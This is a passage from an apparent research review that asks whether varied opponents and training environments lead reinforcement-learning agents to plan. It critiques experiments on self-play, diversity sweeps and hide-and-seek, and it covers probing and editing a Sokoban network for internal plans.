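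In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) made the comparison with another 4-billion-weight model and reported results for each game. One copy learned tic-tac-toe by self-play, and another learned it against a fixed program that chose each move by simulating 100 possible continuations. In the table, 0 is the worst performance Yuan and colleagues observed and 100 is the best possible. Where a game's two seats differ, the scores are for moving first and second.

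| Game | Trained by self-play | Trained against a fixed program |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe (the training game) | 75.3 / 32.1 | 88.0 / 42.0 |
| Connect Four | 30.7 / 14.9 | 20.4 / 5.7 |
| Leduc Hold'em, a small poker game | 58.4 / 27.7 | 47.4 / 35.6 |
| Simple Hanabi, a cooperative card game | 29.8 | 12.2 |
| Kuhn Poker | 74.2 / 3.4 | 63.2 / 28.8 |
| Mini Hanabi | 50.5 | 34.9 |

The model trained against the fixed program did better at tic-tac-toe, partly because its training opponent was also one of the two test opponents. Yuan and colleagues conclude that it had overfitted, meaning it had learned things that worked only in its training conditions. The results for Connect Four and both versions of Hanabi support this, but the poker results do not. Averaged over the two seats, the self-play model scored about the same as the model trained against the fixed program at Leduc Hold'em (43.0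 to 41.5) and lower at Kuhn Poker (38.8 to 46.0).

These scores also depend heavily on the training algorithm. When Yuan and colleagues kept self-play but removed their method for assigning credit to individual turns, the score in Simple Hanabi fell from 29.8 to 19.1, and the score for moving second in Kuhn Poker rose from 3.4 to 28.4. A 10-point difference between agents trained against fixed and adapting opponents is therefore hard to interpret without several replicates of each.

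Yuan and colleagues repeated the comparison with Kuhn Poker as the training game. This time the fixed opponent played its part of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. The model trained against it was slightly worse than the self-play model at Kuhn Poker and scored exactly zero, in every seat, at all five other games. Yuan and colleagues call this strategic mode collapse, but the zeros may have little to do with strategy. An invalid move ended the game with a large penalty, so a model that had stopped producing valid moves would get the same scores.

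Training against a perfect opponent can also teach an agent little. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to play each move equally often, and every strategy has the same average result against it, so the agent has nothing to learn. In Kuhn Poker, an agent facing an equilibrium opponent still loses by making obvious mistakes, such as folding the best card, but several other choices are equally good. An experiment whose only frozen opponent plays an equilibrium strategy could therefore make frozen opponents in general look less useful for training than they are.

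### Random opponents and missing occasions

In Hill (2025), *Co-Evolving Complexity*, the fixed opponents were not only unchanging but very weak. Four defenders moved sideways at one end of a board with ten lanes, while an attacker created enemy units at the other end and chose their speed, health and weapons. Both sides trained together for 500 episodes. In two further treatments, one side trained against an opponent that acted at random. Hill averaged the results over 100 runs and counted how often each side used certain tactics:

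| Tactic | Share of episodes, trained together | Share of episodes, trained against a random opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders spread over different lanes | 92.6% | 13.2% |
| Defenders gather in one lane | 81.4% | 9.3% |
| Attacker sends units down both sides | 94.0% | 13.7% |
| Attacker sends one unit behind another | 98.2% | 21.2% |

Hill concludes that co-adaptation produced the tactics, but longer episodes also gave each side more chances to use them. Episodes lasted 83 steps on average when both sides trained together, and only 14 when a trained attacker faced random defenders. The co-trained attacker sent units down both sides about 26 times as often per episode as the attacker facing random defenders, but only about 4 times as often per step. For the defenders, counting per step instead raises the co-trained side's relative use of tactics, because defenders facing a random attacker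 survived for 216 steps.

Defenders that trained against a random attacker rarely met coordinated attacks, so they had little reason to gather in one lane or spread out, and they survived well without doing either. Hill's numbers show which tactics were useful against each opponent, not which defenders were more capable. Testing both teams against the same new attackers would compare their capability.

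It is also unclear how social this pressure is. The attacker has no body on the board and cannot be attacked. It designs challenges for the defenders, much like the level generators discussed earlier, but it does this during the episode and can see what the defenders are doing. A random attacker differs from it in both skill and ability to learn, so Hill would need a treatment with a skilled but frozen attacker to separate the effects of skill and learning.

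### Partners that an agent has to identify

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, varied the range of partners. Their agents played 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators got 1 point each, two defectors got 0, and a defector facing a cooperator got 2 while the cooperator lost 1. Each learner played half of its episodes against another learner and half against a fixed partner. Five randomly drawn probabilities set how likely the fixed partner was to cooperate in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

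The best strategy depended on the kind of partner, which the agents were not told and had to infer from the partner's moves. Against a partner that always cooperates, an agent should defect and collect 2 points per round. Against one that copies the agent's last move, constant defection earns 2 points once and then nothing, while cooperation earns 1 point per round.

Weis and colleagues found that agents trained only against the frozen partners could learn to identify a partner's behaviour and move to the best response within a single episode, with no change to their weights. This ability looks social, but it developed under conditions that are mathematically a single-agent problem. It required training with varied partners, none of which had to learn.

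Agents used the ability differently depending on whether their partner was also learning. When Weis and colleagues froze one of these adaptable agents and trained a new agent against it, the new agent learned to extort it, steering it into cooperating on unfair terms. Two such extorters then trained against each other and moved towards cooperation, although some runs with one of the two training algorithms later returned to defection.

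In the full experiment, the learners played both other learners and frozen partners, and they ended up cooperating. They ended up defecting if they met only other learners, or if they were told at the start who their partner was. The second control is especially useful because it keeps the same mixture of partners and removes only the need to identify them. Weis and colleagues ran ten replicates and got the same pattern with both algorithms. One algorithm had also trained beforehand on games between random partners, and this earlier training was different in the treatment without frozen partners. That difference can't explain the whole result, because the other algorithm had no such earlier training.

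The experiment provides little evidence about agents that learn to plan. The researchers programmed one algorithm to simulate 15 rounds ahead before each move. Agents trained with the other algorithm, which has no such step, also learned to adapt to their partners.

### Overfitting to an adapting opponent

Training against an opponent that is also learning can narrow an agent's skills. In Singh (2026), *Territory Paint Wars*, two agents, Pink and Green, competed to paint the most squares on a 10 × 10 grid in 250 steps. Each could also lock a square to stop the other from repainting it. The agents had separate networks and trained together.

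The agents Pink and Green trained against each other. After 8,000 episodes, Pink won 73.5 per cent of its games against an opponent that moved at random. After 12,000, it won only 21.6 per cent, far below the roughly 50 per cent that a random player would win. Its win rate against Green stayed near 50 per cent throughout. Singh calls this competitive overfitting, meaning that each agent had specialised in countering the other and had lost the ability to play well against anyone else.

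A win rate far above 50 per cent in training also does not show that an agent plays well. In another run, Singh left out a step that puts all the network's inputs on the same scale. Pink's win rate against Green reached 97 to 100 per cent, which was possible because the two agents had separate networks, so one could dominate the other. Pink won only 12.6 per cent of its games against the random player, although its training games alone would have made it look like the most successful agent in the study.

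Both failures come from single runs, so they show that competitive overfitting can happen, not how common it is. But Singh used ten replicates to test a remedy, replacing Green with a random player in 20 per cent of episodes. Pink then won an average of 77.1 per cent of its games against a random player (range 55.7 to 93.9). The remedy clearly prevented the collapse against the random player, but Pink had now trained against that opponent. Testing whether the remedy made Pink a better player in general would require opponents that Pink had never met, as in Melting Pot.

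### Strength, variety and change over time

Besides making the opponent adapt to the learner, switching from a fixed opponent to self-play usually changes how strong the opponent is relative to the learner, how many kinds of behaviour the learner meets, and whether the opponent changes over time.

An opponent can be too weak or too strong to be the most useful for training. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) compared training against a random player, a copy of the agent, and search programs of increasing strength. Before training, the agent won 56.6 per cent of its games against the random player and between 5.4 and 35.2 per cent against the search programs. Self-play produced the largest improvement. Very weak and very strong opponents both led to less varied games, because the better player kept winning in the same way. Training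 against the random player helped less than self-play even though those games were nearly even, so a matched win rate is not enough on its own.

A fixed opponent that is well matched at first also becomes too weak as the learner improves. In *Search Self-play* (2025), one model set tasks and another solved them. When the task-setter was fixed, the solver's reward quickly levelled off near 0.9. When both trained, the task-setter made its tasks harder as the solver improved, and the solver did better on tests. A fixed set of tasks ordered from easy to hard might have had some of the same benefit.

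Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, came closer to separating these factors. Big 2 is a card game in which four players race to get rid of their cards, so an average player wins 25 per cent of the time. Patwa trained agents against their current selves, against earlier versions of themselves, or against a fixed hand-written strategy called Smart. These are the win rates for the better of two training algorithms:

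| Training opponent | Against a random player | Against a simple greedy strategy | Against Smart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current self | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Earlier selves | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| Smart | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |

Self-play prepared the agent better for Smart than training against Smart did. Patwa suggests that Smart always steered the game into similar situations, so the agent saw too little of the game. But self-play also provided more data, because the agent learned from the decisions of all four players instead of only one. Each result comes from a single trained agent, and the 2.9-point gap between training against current and earlier versions of the agent is small enough to be due to chance. With the other algorithm, training against earlier versions was worse than training against Smart.

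Unlike replayed opponents, earlier versions of the agent also adapt to it, though with a delay. They come from its own training run, so what it learns now determines which opponents it will face later.

Researchers already use several ways of choosing among past versions, mainly to stop self-play from going in circles. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes fictitious self-play, which draws opponents equally from all past versions, and a prioritised form that favours some of them, for example by weighting each one by x(1 − x), where x is the agent's chance of beating it. Applying the same rules to a pool of frozen agents from other runs would make it possible to change variety and strength separately:

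| Treatment | Near the learner's level | Varied | Changes over time | Adapts to the learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One frozen opponent | For part of training at most | No | No | No |
| Frozen pool, drawn at random | Some of the time | Yes | No | No |
| Frozen pool, matched by win rate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only in which opponent it meets |
| Replayed opponents | Usually | Yes | Yes | No |
| Live opponents | Yes, in self-play | Not always | Yes | Yes |

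The results so far suggest that variety among opponents matters a great deal. Training with a varied set of frozen partners was enough for Weis and colleagues' agents to learn to identify whom they were playing, while Singh's agent, trained against a single live opponent, could not beat a random player. The advantage of self-play in the language-model studies could come from adaptation or from a steady supply of opponents at the right level.

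### Adding a replay treatment

None of these comparisons has a replay treatment like the one Zaman and colleagues used for parasites, but two other designs come close. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), an agent learned to attack a Go program by playing its saved versions in order, from an early, weak one to the latest, which was then given increasing time to search. *In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games* (2024) also arranges opponents produced by a learning algorithm from easy to hard. To isolate adaptation, either design would need a matching group that trained against live opponents, and a schedule fixed in advance so that the learner's progress could not affect when the next opponent arrived.

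An experimenter could easily add a replay treatment to an ordinary self-play experiment by saving the network at regular intervals during one run, then training a new learner against the saved versions in order. The new learner should have a different random seed and collect data from the same number of seats as in self-play. Its opponents would then improve about as fast as a live opponent and show the same range of behaviour.

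If the replayed and live groups did equally well on unseen tasks, opponents would not need to adapt to the learner. If the live group did better, the experimenter would still need to check the win rates during training, because a learner that fell behind or got ahead of the recording would face opponents that were too strong or too weak. Some replayed parasites died out for a similar reason: they could not follow their new hosts. Pausing or speeding up the recording to keep the games even would show whether live opponents help only by staying at the right level.

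## Varying the number and structure of training environments

An agent's mazes, kitchens or race tracks can vary during training, as well as its opponents. Hubinger and colleagues expect this variety in environments to favour search. Several experiments have measured the effect of training on more levels, and some also varied the other agents. Agents trained on more levels cope much better with new ones. Whether planning would help them is a separate question, which depends partly on how the levels are built.

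### How a diversity sweep works

In a diversity sweep, an experimenter trains separate agents on different numbers of levels, such as 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, then tests them all on the same new levels. A program usually generates the levels by placing walls, food and starting positions at random within set limits.

Every agent gets the same total number of training steps, because otherwise agents with more levels would also get more practice. With a total of 10 million steps, an agent with one level takes all of them on that level, while an agent with 10,000 levels takes about 1,000 on each. More levels therefore mean less practice on each, and no design can avoid this without letting the total grow with the number of levels. Nesting the sets, so that the set of 100 levels includes the set of 10, also helps because the experimenter can then compare all the agents on a level they all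 trained on.

The generalization gap is an agent's average score on its training levels minus its average score on new ones. An agent that scores 80 in the mazes it trained on and 20 in new mazes has a gap of 60. If another agent trains on more mazes and scores 70 in those and 65 in new ones, its gap is only 5. An agent that stands still and scores 0 everywhere also has a gap of 0, so a small gap is a good sign only if the score on new levels is high.

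### Four games with up to 10,000 levels

In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022) varied the number of training levels in four grid-based games. In HarvestPatch, six players pick apples, which regrow faster when more apples remain nearby. In Traffic Navigation, eight players try to reach their own goals without colliding. In Overcooked, two players cook and deliver tomato soup for a shared reward, and in Capture the Flag, two teams of two compete. The agents trained by self-play for between 500 million and 3 billion steps, depending on the game, and were then tested on 100 new levels. The researchers ran ten replicates for each number of training levels, or nine in Capture the Flag.

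The table gives the average reward on new levels, with the generalization gap in brackets.

| Training levels | HarvestPatch | Traffic Navigation | Overcooked | Capture the Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.9 (55.5) | 6.3 (59.2) | 0.4 (359.2) | 3.0 (210.6) |
| 10 | 101.0 (14.2) | 28.4 (30.3) | 2.8 (342.8) | 45.0 (177.1) |
| 100 | 110.0 (3.5) | 51.4 (8.4) | 103.0 (248.8) | 128.8 (45.6) |
| 1,000 | 109.8 (4.3) | 58.5 (0.2) | 244.6 (52.0) | 147.7 (11.3) |
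| 10,000 | 112.5 (2.2) | 58.9 (0.1) | 274.0 (10.4) | 150.5 (11.2) |

Training on more levels helped in all four games, but the number needed varied a lot. In Overcooked, a player gets 1 point for putting a tomato in a pot and 20 when the pair delivers a soup. Agents trained in one kitchen averaged 0.4 points in other kitchens, so most never got a tomato into a pot. Agents trained in 10,000 kitchens earned 274, or about a dozen soups. Training in ten kitchens barely helped, so an experimenter who stopped there could conclude that variety hardly matters in Overcooked. In Traffic Navigation, agents trained on ten maps earned almost half of the final reward. In HarvestPatch, agents trained on a single level earned 86 per cent of what agents trained on 10,000 levels did.

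The gap between performance on training levels and on new ones sometimes shrank partly because agents got worse at their training levels. In Overcooked, it fell by about 349 points as the number of training levels rose from 1 to 10,000. About 274 points came from better performance in new kitchens and 75 from worse performance in familiar ones. The gap of 55.5 in HarvestPatch is unreliable because some levels have many more apples than others, and an agent trained on one level may have had one with many apples. Testing agents trained on 10,000 levels on that level would show how much reward it offers.

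In Capture the Flag, McKee and colleagues also had the teams play one another and gave them Elo ratings, as in chess. On a level that all the teams had trained on, teams with 100 training levels were rated 1,245 and teams with 10,000 were rated 1,124. On new levels, the teams with 100 were rated 1,248 and those with 10,000 were rated 1,369. A difference of 121 points, as in both cases here, means that the higher-rated team should win about two-thirds of the matches, so the more broadly trained teams would usually lose on the familiar level and win on new ones.

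Performance also depended on how the other players had trained. In Traffic Navigation and Overcooked, agents did better on new levels when their companions had trained on many levels. In HarvestPatch, the highest rewards went to agents that had trained on few levels but played alongside others that had trained on many. This may be because the narrowly trained agents picked greedily while the others left enough apples to regrow. In self-play, giving an agent more levels also changes its companions, so varying the number of levels doesn't vary ecological pressure alone. An experimenter could avoid this by training every agent alongside the same frozen companions.

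### Larger populations and unfamiliar partners

McKee and colleagues varied the partners in a separate experiment. They trained populations of one, two, four or eight agents, and also 16 in Capture the Flag, and drew the players for each episode from the population. Each agent trained for the same number of steps on a single level. The researchers then tested the agents on that level with agents from other populations.

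Larger populations behaved in more varied ways. McKee and colleagues measured this as the probability that two agents from the same population choose different actions in the same situation, which is zero in a population of one. In populations of eight, it averaged 0.54 in Overcooked, 0.49 in HarvestPatch, 0.44 in Capture the Flag and 0.18 in Traffic Navigation. Giving the four agents in a HarvestPatch population different preferences about how to share rewards also raised this probability, from 0.30 to 0.37, without adding agents.

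Training with more partners helped in only two of the games. In Overcooked, the average reward rose from 199.5 for agents trained by self-play to 302.9 for agents from populations of eight. In Capture the Flag, the rating rose from 751 for self-play to 1,145 for populations of 16, and adding the second agent accounted for nearly half of the increase. Population size had no significant effect in HarvestPatch or Traffic Navigation. Traffic Navigation agents behaved much alike even in large populations, which may explain the result there, but HarvestPatch agents varied almost as much as those in Overcooked. McKee and colleagues point out that different actions can lead to the same outcome, so varied behaviour need not present an agent with different problems. HarvestPatch and Traffic Navigation also had only five replicates per population size, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

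Training on more levels helped agents on new levels in all four games, and training with more partners helped them with unfamiliar partners in two of them. The two experiments used different tests, so these results don't show that levels matter more than partners. McKee and colleagues varied population size only in agents trained on one level and never tested those agents on new levels, so their results can't show whether varied partners also prepare an agent for new levels, or whether training on many levels makes varied partners less necessary.

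### Hide-and-seek with and without walls

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) varied the world and the size of the teams together in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. They trained teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with boxes and ramps that agents could move or lock in place. Hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and seekers for finding them.

With full randomization, the teams went through six stages. They began by simply running and chasing, and then the hiders built forts from boxes. Seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and hiders responded by locking the ramps far away. Seekers then learned to ride to the fort on top of a box, and hiders started locking the boxes as well. Baker and colleagues recorded how many stages appeared when they randomized less:

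| Players per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Fixed | None | 2 |

The opponents were learning in all of these settings, but all six stages appeared only when the walls were random, so learning opponents were not enough by themselves. The results suggest that the effect of social pressure depends on environmental variety, with opponents driving each other to develop further when the environment is more varied.

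The effect of team size also depended on the walls, so testing it with only one wall setting would have been misleading. Limiting teams to one player, rather than allowing up to three, cut the number of stages from four to two when there were no walls but made no difference when the walls were random.

Removing the walls reduces variety, but it also takes away parts that hiders use in their forts. The table has no setting in which the walls are present but never move. Adding one would show whether the hiders needed the walls to vary or only needed them to be present.

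### New boards and new rules

McKee and colleagues' levels differ in layout but follow the same rules. *WITNESS* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared new layouts with new rules, using puzzles for language models. The model has to draw a path across a grid from a start to a goal without being told the rules for a valid path. When it submits an invalid path, the game highlights the cells that break a rule, so the model can work out the rules by trial and error. Ning and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B, a language model with 27 billion weights, on 22 games, each with its own rules and a fixed set of five or ten boards.

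Ning and colleagues also kept a set of boards out of training for four of these games. After ten rounds of training, the model completed an average of 4.1 training boards per run, up from 2.1, and 4.0 new boards per run, up from 2.0. They conclude that training doesn't need more boards and that adding rules is better.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because no training run used a different number of boards. The model also had little opportunity to memorise. It made only 80 attempts at each game in those ten rounds, while each Overcooked agent trained for 3 billion steps. Nearly two-thirds of the improvement came from one of the four games. By round 30, the averages had fallen back to 2.9 on the training boards and 3.2 on the new ones.

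Training also helped on 17 games whose rules were not in the training set, though the model remained weak. It solved 122 of 1,700 levels, up from 67. Ning and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on fewer rules, so it is unclear whether the variety of rules caused the improvement.

Ning and colleagues also gave the model written rules for eight games left out of training, to separate finding the rules from using them. They scored it on a scale where 100 means solving every tested level about as efficiently as people do. Before training, the written rules raised its score only from 8.0 to 10.1. After ten rounds of training, they raised it from 15.9 to 47.7. Training had made the model much better at using rules it was given, which may explain more of its progress on unfamiliar games than any improvement in finding rules. The written rules raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5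 from 59.9 to 97.8, so its main difficulty was finding them. The same check would be useful in planning experiments, because an agent that fails in a new world may be able to plan but not know how that world works.

### Choosing levels and opponents together

The hide-and-seek results suggest that the best opponent to train against depends on the level. Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *MAESTRO*, built a training method around this idea. Like some of the level generators described earlier, it looks for high regret, or room for improvement, but in combinations of a level and an opponent. Samvelyan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented example of an agent's regret on four levels against three opponents:

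| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| Opponent B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| Opponent C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

A program that chose the level and the opponent separately would pick level 3 and opponent C, which have the highest average regret. The regret for that pair is 0.4, but the agent has more to gain from playing opponent A on level 1, where its regret is 0.6.

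MAESTRO saves frozen copies of the agent during training and keeps a separate list of high-regret levels for each copy. It usually picks the copy whose list contains the level with the highest regret. It then either trains the agent on a level from that list or tests a random new level to see whether it belongs on the list.

Samvelyan and colleagues compared the method with six alternatives in laser tag and car racing. Each alternative combined one of two ways of choosing levels with one of three ways of choosing opponents. The MAESTRO agents played against agents trained by the other methods on 13 laser-tag levels designed by people and 21 Formula 1 tracks, and did best overall. This is a harder test than the one McKee and colleagues used, because McKee's new levels came from the same generator as the training levels.

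The MAESTRO agents also beat specialists that had trained only on the test level. Similarly, in Capture the Flag, teams trained on 100 levels were rated much higher than teams trained on one, even on the level both had trained on. Knowing a level well is apparently not enough to beat an unfamiliar opponent on it.

The levels that MAESTRO selected changed as the opponents improved. In laser tag, it first tended to select larger grids, where the agent had to navigate mazes. Once stronger opponents were available, it shifted to smaller grids with many walls, where the two players met more often. When Samvelyan and colleagues kept the separate lists of levels but chose opponents at random or by win rate, the agents did worse.

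MAESTRO is useful for training robust agents but less useful for comparing ecological and social pressure, because it changes both in response to the agent. To measure how much each contributes, an experimenter would have to fix the levels and opponents beforehand and train agents on every combination of the two.

### Worlds in which planning pays

Even 10,000 varied levels might never reward planning. *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* (Mugan and MacIver, 2020) instead varied the structure of the world, changing the amount of clutter from none to very dense, with 20 random worlds at each density. In each world, simulated prey had to cross a grid to safety, at least 14 moves away, while a predator chased it.

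The prey used one of two built-in methods. A planning prey had a full map and an accurate model of the predator. Before each move, it simulated up to 5,000 future states, which let it look about six moves ahead. A habit-based prey chose a complete route and followed it to the end. Mugan and MacIver took these routes from the planning prey's successful runs, so both kinds of prey started with the same knowledge.

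Prey that planned survived significantly more often than prey that relied on habit, but only in worlds with a medium amount of clutter. In open worlds, nearly all the successful routes followed the edge, and in very cluttered ones there were few routes to choose from, so prey could do well in both by repeating a route. With medium clutter, open areas lay next to closed ones, and the prey could hide behind obstacles or lure the predator away. The best route in these worlds depended on what the predator did.

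The benefit of planning also depended on how far the prey could see. When Mugan and MacIver limited the prey's sight to five cells or fewer in the worlds with the most varied successful routes, planners survived no more often than prey that relied on habit and could see further. Animals in water face a similar limit. *A short natural history of mental time travels* explains that most things a fish can see are already within striking range, so it has to react quickly.

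Even in a world suited to planning, the prey didn't need to plan all the time. Mugan and MacIver tested a prey that planned only when it entered or crossed well-connected areas and otherwise relied on habit. Its survival was not significantly different from that of a prey that planned before every move.

The predator followed the same rules throughout, so the effect of clutter shows that physical surroundings can determine whether planning helps against a social threat. But the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of planning, because the habit-driven prey never reacted to the predator once it had chosen a route. A network with good reflexes could dodge behind the nearest obstacle without planning ahead. Adding such prey would show how much of the planner's advantage came from looking ahead rather than simply reacting. Planning was also built in, so the experiment shows where it would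 be useful but doesn't test whether training would produce it.

### Why generalization is not evidence of planning

A Traffic Navigation agent could do well on new levels without planning, as a maze agent can by following the left-hand wall. The Traffic Navigation agent receives the direction and distance of its goal and sees the surrounding 11 × 11 cells, so it might step towards the goal and go around whatever is in the way. Its generalization gap would then be close to zero.

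An agent can also plan and still generalize badly. Suppose an Overcooked agent has memorized the map of one kitchen and uses it to find the shortest route to the pot. In a new kitchen it would plan just as carefully, but with the wrong map. A large gap between performance in training and new environments is therefore not evidence against planning. A theorem links sufficiently general competence to having a model of the world, but an agent could have such a model without using it to choose its actions.

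An experimenter could use a diversity sweep to test Hubinger and colleagues' argument about diversity by looking for signs of planning inside agents from every point of the sweep, including those trained on a single level. If the gap between training and test performance closes but these signs don't become more common, the agents have probably found a reflex that works on every level. The experimenter could then look for planners by repeating the sweep with levels where the best available reflex fails, such as partly cluttered worlds where a good route depends on another agent's next few moves.

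## Testing whether a trained agent plans

A learned planner represents possible future actions, evaluates them and acts on the result. Experimenters can start with behavioural tests, which are easy to run and work on almost any agent. But an agent with good reflexes can pass many of these tests without planning, so experimenters also have to look inside the network, first for something that resembles a plan and then for evidence that the agent uses it.

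### Changing the world and giving extra time

One behavioural test is to fix a trained agent's weights and block its usual route. An agent that has memorised the route will keep walking into the obstacle. A planner should find the best remaining route, but an agent with a reflex for stepping around obstacles might find it too. To distinguish the two, the block should be visible but far away. Suppose an agent stands at a fork where the left-hand corridor is the shorter way to food, and a wall appears at the far end of that corridor. A planner should turn right immediately, while an agent with only reflexes will probably go left and turn back at the wall. The first move is therefore more informative than whether the agent eventually gets the food.

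Another test is to change the rewards. A network with fixed weights learns nothing from new rewards, so the agent has to be able to see the change. For example, signs in each training level could show how much red and blue food are worth, and the test could use pairs of values that never appeared together in training.

A third test is whether an agent does better when it has more time to think. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, included this in a purely behavioural definition of planning, along with generalizing to new situations and learning from little data. They pointed out that a network trained to imitate a planner almost perfectly might not look ahead internally, and asked whether a definition of planning should exclude it.

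The main test was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network, called a DRC, has a memory laid out like the board and updates it several times before each move. It has no built-in model of the game and no search procedure. After a billion training steps it solved 99 per cent of new levels, compared with 84 per cent for a network built to simulate future moves. It also learned faster, solving 80 per cent after 20 million steps, when no other network solved more than 25 per cent.

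Neither result is strong evidence of planning, because reflexes can generalize and a memory shaped like the board could also speed up the learning of reflexes. The thinking-time result is stronger evidence. In this test, the agent stands still at the start of a level while its network keeps processing the same picture. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a similar DRC and found that six thinking steps raised its success rate by 4.7 per cent. The agent also gained extra processing steps by walking in circles before it pushed a box. When they retrained it with a small bonus for standing still, it replaced some of the circling with standing still, and the total number of spare steps stayed the same.

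In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) designed levels to test what the agent uses extra thinking time for. The agent starts next to a box that it could push straight onto a target at the entrance to a corridor, but doing so would permanently block the way to another box and target at the far end. The agent solved at least half the levels without any thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, but needed three steps to do so when it was 14 squares long. A general improvement from extra processing would not obviously explain why the agent needs more time for longer corridors.

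The thinking test can also miss a planner. A network without memory gives the same output whenever it sees the same picture, so thinking steps can't help it, even if it works out a plan in a single pass through its layers. A network with memory may benefit only slightly. A small DRC trained by Bush and colleagues solved 0.8 per cent more medium-difficulty levels with five thinking steps, although the internal tests described below gave similar results for it and for their main agent.

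### Reading a plan from the network

Bush and colleagues examined the internals of a DRC that plays on an 8 × 8 board with four boxes. Each of the DRC's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square and updates them three times per move. Each update is called a tick. After 250 million training steps, the agent solved 97.3 per cent of unseen levels.

The researchers began by guessing what a plan might consist of, and chose two labels for each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either label can also be "never". The labels can't be filled in until the episode is over, so if they can be read from the network's activity halfway through, the network contains a prediction of its own behaviour.

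Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the labels. Each probe takes the 32 numbers that one layer stores for a square, computes a weighted sum for each of the five possible labels, and picks the label with the highest sum. A probe has only 160 weights, so it can do little computation of its own. They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes with new levels.

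Accuracy would be a misleading score because the right answer for most squares is "never". Bush and colleagues used the F1 score instead, which combines precision (the share of squares given a label that really have it) and recall (the share of squares with that label that the probe finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They calculated it for each label and took the average. In the second layer, the average was 0.93 for box moves and 0.86 for the agent's own moves. Probes given only the raw contents of the square scored 0.25 and 0.23. The raw probe for box moves still scored 0.96 on "never", which shows that one common label can hide a failure on all the others.

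Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores its plan as a list of moves, by training probes to predict its action at each of the next ten steps. These probes took a whole layer as input and had 10,240 weights, but they did only slightly better than probes trained on the raw board. The agent seems to store its plan as a map of routes instead. An experimenter who had tested only for a list of moves might have wrongly concluded that the agent had no plan.

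Probe readings after every tick showed routes growing forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some levels, the network first formed an obvious route that could not work, then replaced it with a longer one. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, the network had 15 extra ticks, during which the plan came closer to what the agent eventually did.

Bush and colleagues also changed the walls during an episode. When a new wall blocked a planned route, the network formed another route in all five published examples. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in three of five examples. They suggest that the network treats some routes as finished and stops looking for better ones. Blocking a route is therefore probably a more sensitive test than opening one. These examples show that the network can revise its plans, but there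 are too few to show how often it does.

### Editing the plan

Bush and colleagues edited the network's activity to test whether the agent acts on the information the probes detect. A probe uses 32 weights for each label, and adding those weights to the numbers stored for a square pushes the network towards representing that label there.

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent chose the short one. The researchers then wrote "never" on the short route and a direction at the start of the long one, and counted how often the agent solved the level the long way. As a control, they made edits of similar size with random weights.

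| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe score for the agent's moves | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Agent takes the long path after an edit | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Same, with random edits | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Probe score for box moves | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Agent pushes the box the long way after an edit | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Same, with random edits | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

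Random edits to the agent's path worked surprisingly often, and the results varied widely between sets of random weights. Perhaps disturbing the activity along the short path is sometimes enough to make the agent avoid it. The edits to box routes in the third layer are more convincing because random edits almost never had the same effect.

A successful edit may not show planning, because even a network with only reflexes has to represent its next action somewhere, and changing that representation would steer the agent. A better test is to edit a later step of the plan and see whether an earlier action changes. Bush and colleagues did this in 200 levels like the ones with corridors, none of which the agent could solve without thinking time. They edited the network's representation of the entrance square to encode that the agent would step into the corridor, and did not edit the representation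 of the box beside it. When they made this edit in the second layer, the agent usually pushed the box out of the way first and solved the level. A stored next action can't explain this, because the edit concerned a later move.

### How a probe can find information the agent never uses

When an agent always follows the left-hand wall, its position and the layout of the maze determine where it will be in ten steps. If its network carries enough information about both, a probe might learn to work out the agent's route from them, even though the agent only ever computes its next step. The probe's accurate predictions wouldn't show that the agent plans.

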